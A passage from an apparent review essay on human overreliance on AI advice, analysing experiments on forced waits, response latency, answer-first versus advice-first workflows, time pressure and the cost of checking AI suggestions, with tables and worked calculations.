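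There was no overall gain, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that, when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad as well as less compliant, since agreement fell by 16 points for wrong suggestions and by about 5 for right ones.

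Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. On these figures, a forcing design raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it breaks even if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the design would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. This calculation is rough, because the 5-point loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages and people might treat a better AI differently. It still suggests that forcing designs make most sense when the AI errs often or its errors are especially serious.

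These results combine all three forcing designs, so they don't show that a wait works on its own. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three. But each design had only about 44 participants, who each saw three wrong suggestions, so even fairly large differences could have gone undetected. The on-demand design could also have reduced overreliance because some people never clicked the button.

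Participants disliked the forcing designs less than the paper's abstract implies. They rated these designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither of these two differences was significant, and they found the task no more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability partly on the finding that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI will tend to follow its errors under any design, so this correlation doesn't show that the most effective designs were the most disliked.

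The ratings fell mainly among people with a high "Need for Cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. Their average liking dropped from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust from 3.89 to 3.56, while people with a low Need for Cognition reported no significant change. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy thinking. This holds for getting both choices right when the AI was wrong, where the high group improved from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved almost equally at choosing which ingredient to remove, the high group from 8% to 29% and the low group from 9% to 26%.

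### What people infer from a slow answer

The wait design drew on *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which varied an algorithm's response time in simple visual recognition tasks. People followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the responses were slower. In interviews, participants said they often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each made their estimates, and to compare the two.

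This is the best evidence that a delay alone can improve reliance, but it concerns how well people judged an algorithm as a whole. That is easier than spotting a good algorithm's occasional errors, because a few obvious mistakes can reveal a poor adviser. An overseer of a usually reliable AI has to notice the one suggestion in 20 that is wrong, and a better opinion of the AI overall could make them less likely to notice it.

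A delay can also change how much people rely on an AI without making them think more, because they treat the delay as information about the AI. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) ran an advice-taking experiment with 116 students and found that longer response times went with less algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Efendić, Van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found the reverse in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. They argue that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so a slow forecast seems careful only when it comes from a human. Maastricht University's summary of that work, *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, reports 1,928 participants in total and suggests that managers adjust response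 times so that staff trust algorithmic predictions more. That would also increase reliance on wrong predictions, unless staff got better at spotting them.

Language models take longer to produce some answers than others, so users may mistake a delay for careful reasoning. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone. All three groups used the same model, so the longer waits did not improve the answers. Yet people rated the answers as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the information, the number of prompts they sent or how often they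 copied the answers.

People are less tolerant of delays in spoken-style conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), participants found slower virtual characters less competent and were less willing to talk to them again.

Data from everyday use suggest that the way an answer appears matters more than the length of the wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. The site randomly either streamed a new answer as the model wrote it or displayed a stored answer at once. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of votes (ignoring ties) when streamed and 29% when displayed at once. Visitors also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once, so their stated reasons were a poor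 guide to what had influenced them.

Delays had a different effect when both answers were streamed. Chen and colleagues studied delays in 324,029 conversations, where congestion at the companies supplying the models slowed some answers regardless of their content. Slower answers received no detectable extra votes, but each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Users can check an answer by asking a follow-up question, so delays may discourage some checking, although many follow-up questions have other purposes.

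### Whether people use the time

Free time alone does not ensure that people scrutinize AI advice. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately followed 64% of the wrong suggestions, even though they had no deadline and could have studied each photograph for 30 seconds before answering. Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat $2.50, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch, so almost everyone earned more per hour by answering quickly. Pausing the clock leaves that incentive in place, because a person who skips the check still finishes sooner, whereas an imposed wait removes it until the wait ends, because hurrying saves no time.

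People can still spend the wait doing nothing. Among the 140 people in Tan and colleagues' study who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds rather than 20. About 45% said the delays had little or no effect, and 31% took them as a sign that the AI was thinking. Five is probably an undercount, because participants were asked how delays had affected their use and judgment of the AI, not directly what they did while waiting. Still, the responses give little support to the idea that people naturally fill a delay with careful thought.

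The difference in tasks may explain why Park and colleagues' participants described so much more reflection. People can form their own opinion of an image while they wait for an algorithm to judge it, but people waiting for a chatbot to draft a slogan have no draft to check yet. If this is right, a wait before the advice should help most when the person already has what they need to answer. Neither study tested this. The research methods may also explain the difference, because the interviews asked people about their thinking in a way that a short survey didn't.

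A wait after the advice could work differently, because the person might use it to look for errors or to think of reasons why the AI is right. In Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, people who lost money for errors spent longer on the advice, and two of the three groups became worse at resisting wrong suggestions. That is consistent with people using the time to justify the AI's answer, though Haduong and Smith didn't record what participants were thinking. But there is some evidence that extra time weakens anchoring, so a wait after the advice may still help.

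Telling people what to check may work better than giving them more time. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental workload. Doing both presumably took longest, but it was less effective than the questions about assumptions alone. If extra time were enough to make people scrutinise the plan, doing both should have worked at least as well. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, even though those questions reduced overreliance less.

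Ghosh and colleagues didn't include a group that simply waited for as long as the questions took. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) includes such a control in its study of access to generative AI. One group unlocks the AI by engaging with the task, while another gets access after a comparable delay, whether or not they engage. Any difference between these groups would come from the engagement rather than the delay. A similar test of paused clocks would need at least three groups: one with a running clock, one whose clock stops while they read and check the advice, and one with the same pause but a minimum time before they can answer. Comparing the first two would show whether people use the extra time when it is optional, and comparing the last two would show whether making them wait improves their corrections.

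Designers also need to decide which choice to slow down. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists reviewing an AI's diagnoses and found that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions while adding little delay. Simulated clinicians can't show how real ones would behave, but the result illustrates a risk. If people can accept the AI's advice with one click but must confirm a decision to overrule it, the extra step makes correcting the AI harder and may increase overreliance.

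## Advice before or after the person's own answer

Buçinca and colleagues used an answer-first rule as one of their cognitive forcing functions in the meal experiment, which had no time limit. A time limit makes that rule harder to follow. Suppose a puzzle takes 40 seconds to solve, and the AI's suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and another 15 to check. If the suggestion comes first, a person can accept it after 5 seconds or finish checking it after 20. If the person has to answer first, they need 40 seconds for the puzzle, then 5 to 20 more to use the suggestion. With a 30-second limit, a person who sees the suggestion first has time to check it, but a person who must answer first has to guess and then weigh the AI's advice against that guess.

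*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, notes that having people answer before they see the advice can make them less willing to take good advice as well as bad, even without a time limit. Showing the advice first saves time, but people may accept bad advice if they don't check it well enough. If they can confirm in 15 seconds that a suggestion is plausible but need a minute to confirm that it is the best option, a short deadline will push them towards accepting it once it seems plausible.

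### Prescribing medicine to aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested advice given before and after the person's own answer, with and without a timer. Participants played doctors prescribing one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Every alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. Vitamins also fit that alien but account for fewer of its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a suitable but inferior one 0.5, and anything else 0.

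The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its accuracy was 0.70 if an inferior medicine counts as half correct. It gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. A participant could quickly confirm that the recommended medicine fitted, but had to work through the other rules to be sure that nothing fitted better. Swaroop and colleagues included the inferior medicines because they expected people to accept them easily. They measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants matched.

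One group saw the AI's advice before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could revise. A third had no AI. In a fourth, "mixed" group, each puzzle was randomly assigned to one of these three conditions.

The timer set a soft deadline of 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. People in the answer-first group got a fresh 20 seconds to reconsider after answering. A second timer counted down the whole shift. The "untimed" participants saw neither timer, but their shifts were just as long and they also had to treat as many aliens as possible.

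In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. The type of shift that came first was chosen at random.

| Experiment 1 | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 0.59 | 63 | 41 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.74 | 0.72 | 48 | 39 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
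| Answer-first | 0.75 | 0.75 | 65 | 56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.65 | 61 | 44 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Answering first took 17 seconds longer per puzzle than getting advice first, with or without the timer. Swaroop and colleagues had predicted that the timer would increase overreliance in the advice-first group. Overreliance in that group rose from 51% to 56%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

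### Habits that outlast the timer

The study's design probably contributed to that weak result. People whose first shift was untimed behaved differently in their second untimed shift, which came after a timed one. They kept working at much the same pace as they had under the timer. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to do the puzzles quickly and kept the habit, even if it made them somewhat less accurate.

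Such carry-over can hide most of a timer's effect. Half the participants worked in the order untimed, timed, untimed, timed, and the other half in the reverse order. Of the four untimed shifts across the two orders, only the opening shift of the first order came before any timer. If a timer changed people's behaviour permanently, the other three untimed shifts would look just like timed ones, and comparing timed with untimed shifts would show a quarter of the true effect.

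The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute shift, with timers on the screen either throughout or not at all.

| Experiment 2 | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
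| Answer-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In the second experiment, the timer raised overreliance in the advice-first group by 18 points (p = 0.008) and cut the time per puzzle by 35 seconds. The first experiment had found effects of 5 points and 9 seconds, close to a quarter of those (4.5 points and about 9 seconds). The match is partly luck, because the carry-over was probably not complete. Without an AI, people sped up by 22 seconds in the first experiment and 42 seconds in the second, so the first effect was about half the second rather than a quarter.

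Practice also makes people faster, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Participants in the second experiment who never saw a timer had just as long to practise, but they averaged 76 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first. In the untimed shifts of the first experiment, the advice-first average was 48 seconds.

Other experiments that give the same people timed and untimed trials, such as Haduong and Smith's with hotel reviews and Rosbach and colleagues' with pathologists, may understate the effect of the clock for the same reason. The form of AI help may also have effects that carry over. In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found signs that people learn to use an AI's help differently depending on which form of help they saw earlier, though that analysis was exploratory.

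### What people gained and lost by answering first

In the second experiment, accuracy hardly differed between the forms of advice, with or without the timer. Overreliance rose by 18 points, but this could lower accuracy only slightly because only 40% of the AI's recommendations were inferior or wrong. The rise therefore affected about 7 puzzles in 100, and some of those still earned half a point. Even if everyone would otherwise have found the best medicine, accuracy would have fallen by only about 5 points. The actual fall was 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.

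Speed differed more. At the timed group's average pace, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift and score roughly 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and score roughly 17. Without the timer, both would score about 12. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first gives the better trade-off between accuracy and time under pressure, and this scoring clearly supports that conclusion.

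But the faster group would also follow about seven inferior or wrong recommendations per shift, compared with about four for the group that answered first. The five-point advantage would disappear if each such recommendation followed carried a penalty about 1.6 points larger than the scoring already applies. Mistakes in a puzzle about aliens don't warrant that extra penalty, but a hospital might well set a higher one for a wrong prescription.

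The experiment shows that, among people with a timer, those who got advice first overrelied more than those who answered first (p = 0.04). It is less certain that answering first protects people from the effect of the timer. With a timer, overreliance rose by 18 points in the advice-first group and by 8 points, from 36% to 44%, in the answer-first group. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 9 points on that 10-point difference.

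The two groups also saw different clocks. A person in the answer-first group who used all of the first 60 seconds and then got 20 more had a recommended total of 80 seconds, a third more than the advice-first group had. Some of the extra care in the answer-first group may have come from the additional time rather than from answering before seeing the advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared a one-step workflow, in which participants saw an X-ray together with the AI's findings, with a two-step workflow that asked for their own diagnosis first. Swaroop and colleagues report that the time spent on the task did not differ between the two. A plausible reason is that someone reading an X-ray has to study the image in either workflow, so recording an opinion adds little time. In an alien puzzle, by contrast, a person who already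 has advice can skip most of the rules.

The best order may also depend on the person. Participants' overreliance in the first half of the shift predicted their overreliance in the second, and Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups on that basis. Within the timed mixed group, participants who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. These figures come from perhaps 23 people in each half, who saw around four hard puzzles of each kind. Part of the result also follows from how the participants were split, since people who often copy bad advice will tend to score badly when it comes first.

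Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify in advance the people who would rely too much on the AI, so a system would have to identify them from how they work. Buçinca and Gajos have since tried this, using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to choose which help to show. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases the resulting human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone.

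### Advice that appears less often

Showing people advice on only some questions can make them follow it more when it appears, even if the aim is to keep them thinking. Swaroop and colleagues call this the scarcity effect and credit it to Noti and Chen (2022), who studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Noti and Chen's system gave a recommendation only when it was more likely than the person to be right. This improved the joint decisions, and people relied on the advice more than when they always saw it.

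In that study, it made sense to follow scarce advice more, because its appearance was a sign of quality. The mixed group in the alien experiment is a cleaner test, because advice appeared at random. Without a timer, people in that group still overrelied on advice-first recommendations significantly more than people who got advice first on every puzzle (p = 0.001). They were also faster on advice-first puzzles, taking 60 seconds compared with 76. One possible explanation is that people who have just worked through a page of rules alone are relieved to be given an answer.

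Swaroop and colleagues found no significant scarcity effect with the timer on. They infer that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing further. They may be right, but the test is weak and could easily have missed a modest effect. A person in the timed mixed group saw about 22 puzzles. About seven of these came with advice first, and the recommendation was inferior or wrong on only about three of those seven.

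The two studies also had different results on order. Noti and Chen found the effect when people answered before seeing the advice, while Swaroop and colleagues found it only when the advice came first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the length of the task explains the difference. Their participants spent close to a minute on each puzzle, compared with about 10 seconds per question in Noti and Chen's study, and people may trust their own answer more after working on it that long.

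### Time to look and time to reconsider

An answer-first task has two phases, and a deadline can shorten either one. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited them separately in spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. They varied the observation time, which participants had before giving a first answer without the AI, and the decision time, which participants had for weighing the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer.

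The effect of a shorter observation time depended on the task. Decision time had a clearer effect, with people following the AI more when they had longer to decide. They generally kept their first answers.

This looks like the opposite of the alien experiment, where a timer led people to follow the AI more. The two results fit together if a shortage of time makes people keep whatever answer is already in front of them. In an advice-first task that is the AI's answer, and in an answer-first task it is their own. Suppose the person and the AI disagree, and let *s* be the chance that the person finishes reconsidering before time runs out. Then:

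chance of ending with the AI's answer, answer-first = s × (chance that reconsidering favours the AI)

chance of ending with the AI's answer, advice-first = 1 − s × (chance that reconsidering favours the person)

Suppose a deadline cuts the chance that people reconsider, *s*, from 0.9 to 0.5, and that reconsidering favours the advice half the time and the person's own answer half the time. The rate of following the advice then falls from 45% to 25% when people answer first, but rises from 55% to 75% when they see the advice first. The same deadline makes people look stubborn in the first design and gullible in the second, though they judge the advice equally well in both.

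Other evidence supports the advice-first half of this account. *Deciding Fast and Slow* describes anchoring on an AI's answer as a bias that time can reduce, and a time-based strategy worked in its user experiment. The pathologists' shift towards the AI under time pressure also fits, because they made their own first estimates two weeks before seeing the AI's, so their task was much closer to advice-first.

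The evidence supports the answer-first half of the account less well. In the hotel-review experiment, people with explanations accepted good advice less often under time pressure, as the account predicts, but they also accepted bad advice more often, which it does not predict. In the alien experiment, overreliance in the answer-first group was slightly higher with the timer, not lower.

A hurried first phase could explain both exceptions. A person who has rushed a first answer has less reason to defend it, and this may outweigh the lack of time to reconsider. Cao and colleagues' mixed results for observation time do not rule this out. Swaroop and colleagues did not vary the two phases separately, so their data can't show whether this explanation is right. Cao and colleagues' result also combines good and bad advice, so extra decision time may simply have helped people recognise good advice.

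### Longer tasks

The disadvantage of starting without AI is easier to see in a task that takes many minutes. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and wrote an essay to justify their decision. People in a pilot study with no time limit took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30. Each participant could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

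With 10 minutes, essays scored 3.80 on average with early access to the chatbot, 3.49 with continuous access, 2.75 with no access, and lower still with late access. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, although Zhi and colleagues describe the lower scores of people who started with the chatbot as a trend. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who started without the chatbot but did little for the others. In the 30-minute sessions, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

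Judging by the interaction logs, this may be because people who started with the chatbot treated its list of arguments as a finished job. In a University of Chicago article about the study, Fu reports that they produced hardly any more arguments of their own in 30 minutes than in 10, while people who started alone produced many more with the extra time. Those who started with the chatbot also went back to the documents less once they were writing.

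The reversal is consistent with the idea that answering first helps only when people have time to form a judgement. In the 10-minute session, people with late access had under seven minutes to work with seven documents on their own, then three minutes to use the chatbot and finish. But the essay score mostly counts valid arguments and references to the documents, and in testing the chatbot never misrepresented a document. The study therefore measures how people build on basically sound help, and can't show whether starting alone makes them better at catching bad advice.

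### When people have no answer of their own

Requiring people to answer before they see AI advice gives them a position to defend only if they can come up with an answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer that counted for points.

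The teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and choosing perfectly between them would have been right 77.6% of the time. On about half the questions, the players had no answer or little confidence in their answer, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

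Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases and failed to take good advice in 3.9%. They describe the second figure as a share of the opportunities to take good advice, but their accuracy figures are more consistent with it being a share of all questions. On about 38% of questions, the team was wrong while at least one of its AIs was right, so teams would have missed about one in ten of these opportunities. That is still a good record for teams of players who were skilled in their own field and got better at choosing between disagreeing AIs as the rounds went on.

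The teams did worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one. In those cases, they failed to take the correct advice 64.5% of the time. An advice-first rule would remove this false confirmation, since the team would have no recorded answer for the AI to confirm. But it might also have led the teams to lose some of the right answers that they defended so well. No team in the tournament saw the advice first, so the low rate of overreliance could reflect the order, the players' expertise or having two AIs to compare.

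### Contributing without seeing the answer

A person can also contribute to a decision without judging the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for people to work with GPT-5-mini on questions where the model had low confidence. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, before they answered. In the second, the model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, gave a person the subtasks in which it had low confidence, and assembled the final answer itself.

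On the 122 test questions, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. Seeing the model's two suggested answers raised this to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone at 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that seeing the model's answers caused overreliance. The evidence is weak, because people did not become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and advice that contains the right answer will help more than advice that may not. Their observation that people anchored on the first suggestion, even when the second was right, is stronger evidence.

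The subtasks produced no such gap between questions that the model got right and wrong, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because participants worked without seeing the model's answers. This contradicts their description of the method, in which participants saw the AI's proposed answers to the subtasks. Either way, the final answers were right only 26.3% of the time, slightly less often than those of people working alone. Subtasks helped on questions about long texts and on fact-finding, but scored zero on all three sets of questions about deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model wrote subtasks about gardening, so participants were never asked about the possible deception.

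## The price of thinking and of asking for help

Checking takes time, so a person who checks every suggestion may lose more than the AI's errors would have cost. A simple rule compares the two. Checking a suggestion is worthwhile if

(chance it is wrong) × (chance that checking fixes it) × (loss avoided) > (cost per second) × (seconds needed)

Suppose an AI is wrong on one suggestion in five, a check fixes half of its errors, and each error costs $2. A check then saves 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 = $0.20 on average. If time costs one cent a second, a check is worthwhile only if it takes no more than 20 seconds. Someone who would need 30 seconds should accept the suggestion unchecked, even though they will sometimes follow wrong advice.

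The rule leaves out the harm done when checking sometimes leads people to reject good advice. If checking makes the person reject 5% of right suggestions, at $2 each, it costs 0.8 × 0.05 × $2 = $0.08 on average. That leaves 12 cents of benefit, enough to pay for only 12 seconds of checking. If the person rejects 12.5% of right suggestions, the check is worth nothing even when time is free.

The rule also treats a check as all or nothing, but people can usually stop partway. Suppose the first 14 seconds catch half of the AI's errors, the next 14 catch half of the rest, and so on. If each second costs one cent, the person should stop after about 14 seconds, because each further second would save less than a cent.

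Pausing the clock lowers the cost per second, though rarely to zero. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, the all-or-nothing check is worth doing if it takes up to 200 seconds, instead of 20. The person who can stop partway should continue for about 60 seconds, and will catch about 95% of the errors instead of half. But a pause doesn't help someone who couldn't recognise the error however long they had.

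Charging people for the time they spend thinking can increase their reliance on AI advice, because accepting a suggestion becomes more attractive than checking it. Charging for the advice can reduce reliance by making people more inclined to work alone than to ask.

### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route through the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the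 mistake.

The easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The second study replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to follow square by square. In the fourth, 114 people worked on hard mazes and earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

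The table gives the estimated changes in overreliance, apparently in log-odds. On that scale, a fall of 1 would take overreliance from 50% to 27%, and a fall of 2 would take it to 12%.

| What changed | Mazes | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, no route shown | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted route added | easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
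| Highlighted route added | medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted route added | hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of one | hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions took so much effort to follow that they were no better than showing no route.

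Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable bias. The difficulty results alone can't establish this, because people may have tried to check the larger mazes and failed. The bonus results are better evidence, since only the pay changed. Participants earned about $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second, and the AI had been wrong on one practice maze in five. A perfect check was therefore worth 0.2 cents at the low bonus, less than one second's pay, and 10 cents at the high bonus, or 30 seconds' pay.

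People also checked the AI's suggestions when no bonus was offered. In an exploratory third study, 15 participants saw a version in which the AI's route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and they rejected every wrong suggestion. People seem to need little reward for a check that takes only a glance. But with so few participants and about three wrong suggestions each, the true rate of overreliance could still be several percent.

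The fifth study measured how much participants would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation, and the offer changed until they had little preference. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits per maze, or roughly two cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, even though each credit was worth twice as much money there.

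These results seem to conflict with the hotel-review experiment, where a penalty for errors slowed people down but didn't make them better at resisting wrong advice. The rule can explain both, because raising the stakes does little when checking rarely fixes the error, as with the hotel reviews. The maze bonus also worked without feedback after each answer, so money may have contributed more to the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study than the hotel-review experiment suggests.

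A maze solution is unusually easy to check, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall must be right. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted route to the line of future moves that a chess program might show to justify its suggestion. But a line of legal chess moves can still lose, because the opponent may have a better reply than the one shown. Looking for that reply can take as long as finding a good move without help.

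### Paying for help by the move

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) charged participants for both time and help. The 66 participants solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a six-by-six grid to clear a path for a red car. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3. Every second cost one cent and every move by the AI cost five cents, so a person working alone had 300 seconds. The bonus was the average amount left over from seven puzzles, so each cent saved on a puzzle added about a seventh of a cent to the bonus.

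The participants formed three groups of 22. One group had no AI. Another could press a button at any time and choose how many moves the AI should make. Before each puzzle, the third group chose how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. Everyone first solved two puzzles alone, to measure their skill, and then five under their group's rules.

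The AI took half a second to a second per move while the clock kept running, so each move cost about six cents once that time was included. Help was worth buying when the person would have needed more than about six seconds to make the same progress. On a puzzle with an 18-move solution, the AI could solve the whole puzzle for about $1, so a person who could solve it in under 100 seconds would save money by working alone. On the hardest puzzle, which took at least 55 moves, the AI's fees and time came to more than $3, and people had to do some of the work themselves.

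People with help from an AI solved the puzzles more directly but did not get further. Luo and colleagues measured precision as progress divided by the number of moves. Precision was higher in both groups with an AI (the odds ratios for the group without one were 0.48 against the button group and 0.46 against the timer group). This doesn't show that people's own moves improved, because the measure included the AI's moves, which were always optimal. The groups did not differ in how much of each puzzle they solved (p = 0.93) or in progress per dollar (p = 0.47). People without an AI kept more money than the timer group (p = 0.049), and perhaps more than the button group (p = 0.08).

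Both groups with an AI used it on about 70% of puzzles. On those puzzles, the AI made 24 moves on average in the button group and 21 in the timer group, which used up more than a third of the budget.

People in the button group paused for 4.7 seconds on average before asking for help. The typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the person's other pauses in the same puzzle, which suggests that people asked when they were stuck. The average request was for about six moves and cost roughly as much as 30 seconds of thinking. Whether five seconds was too soon depends on how long they would have stayed stuck, which can't be known from these data. The timer group paused for longer, 7.3 seconds on average, but they had set the wait before they saw the puzzle, so its length is weaker evidence of when they felt stuck.

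People who used the AI more also rated it more highly, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a "trust-driven overreliance dynamic". But the AI never gave wrong advice, so at worst people paid too much for good advice. The study shows when people seek help, but it could not test whether they would correct a bad move. Some participants thought the AI's moves were random or pointless, and one suspected that it sometimes chose incorrect moves on purpose. People who misjudge optimal moves this badly might also reject good suggestions from a less reliable AI.

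The study also can't show how the charge affected demand for help, because everyone faced the same prices. Five cents may have been close to the break-even price for these puzzles, which would explain why help made so little difference to progress per dollar.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a trial, registered in 2026 and with no posted results, that measures what people would pay for help from an AI. The researchers plan to have 400 people complete three sets of 30 object-counting tasks, one set with an AI that is right two thirds of the time and one without. Before the third set, participants state the most they would pay for the AI. The computer then draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05, and anyone who offered at least that much gets the AI at the drawn price. Because an offer affects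 whether participants buy the AI but not what they pay, they have no reason to misstate what it is worth to them.

Each correct answer earns 25 cents, and each wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. An AI that raises someone's accuracy by five percentage points is worth about 56, 75 or 94 cents to them over 30 tasks, so Chupak and colleagues expect people to pay more when the penalty is higher. Despite the title, the trial doesn't vary the time limit, so it won't show whether people pay more for help when they are in a hurry. It records separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they copy it into their answer with an autofill button, which will help distinguish asking for advice from relying on it.

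### Dividing a fixed amount of time

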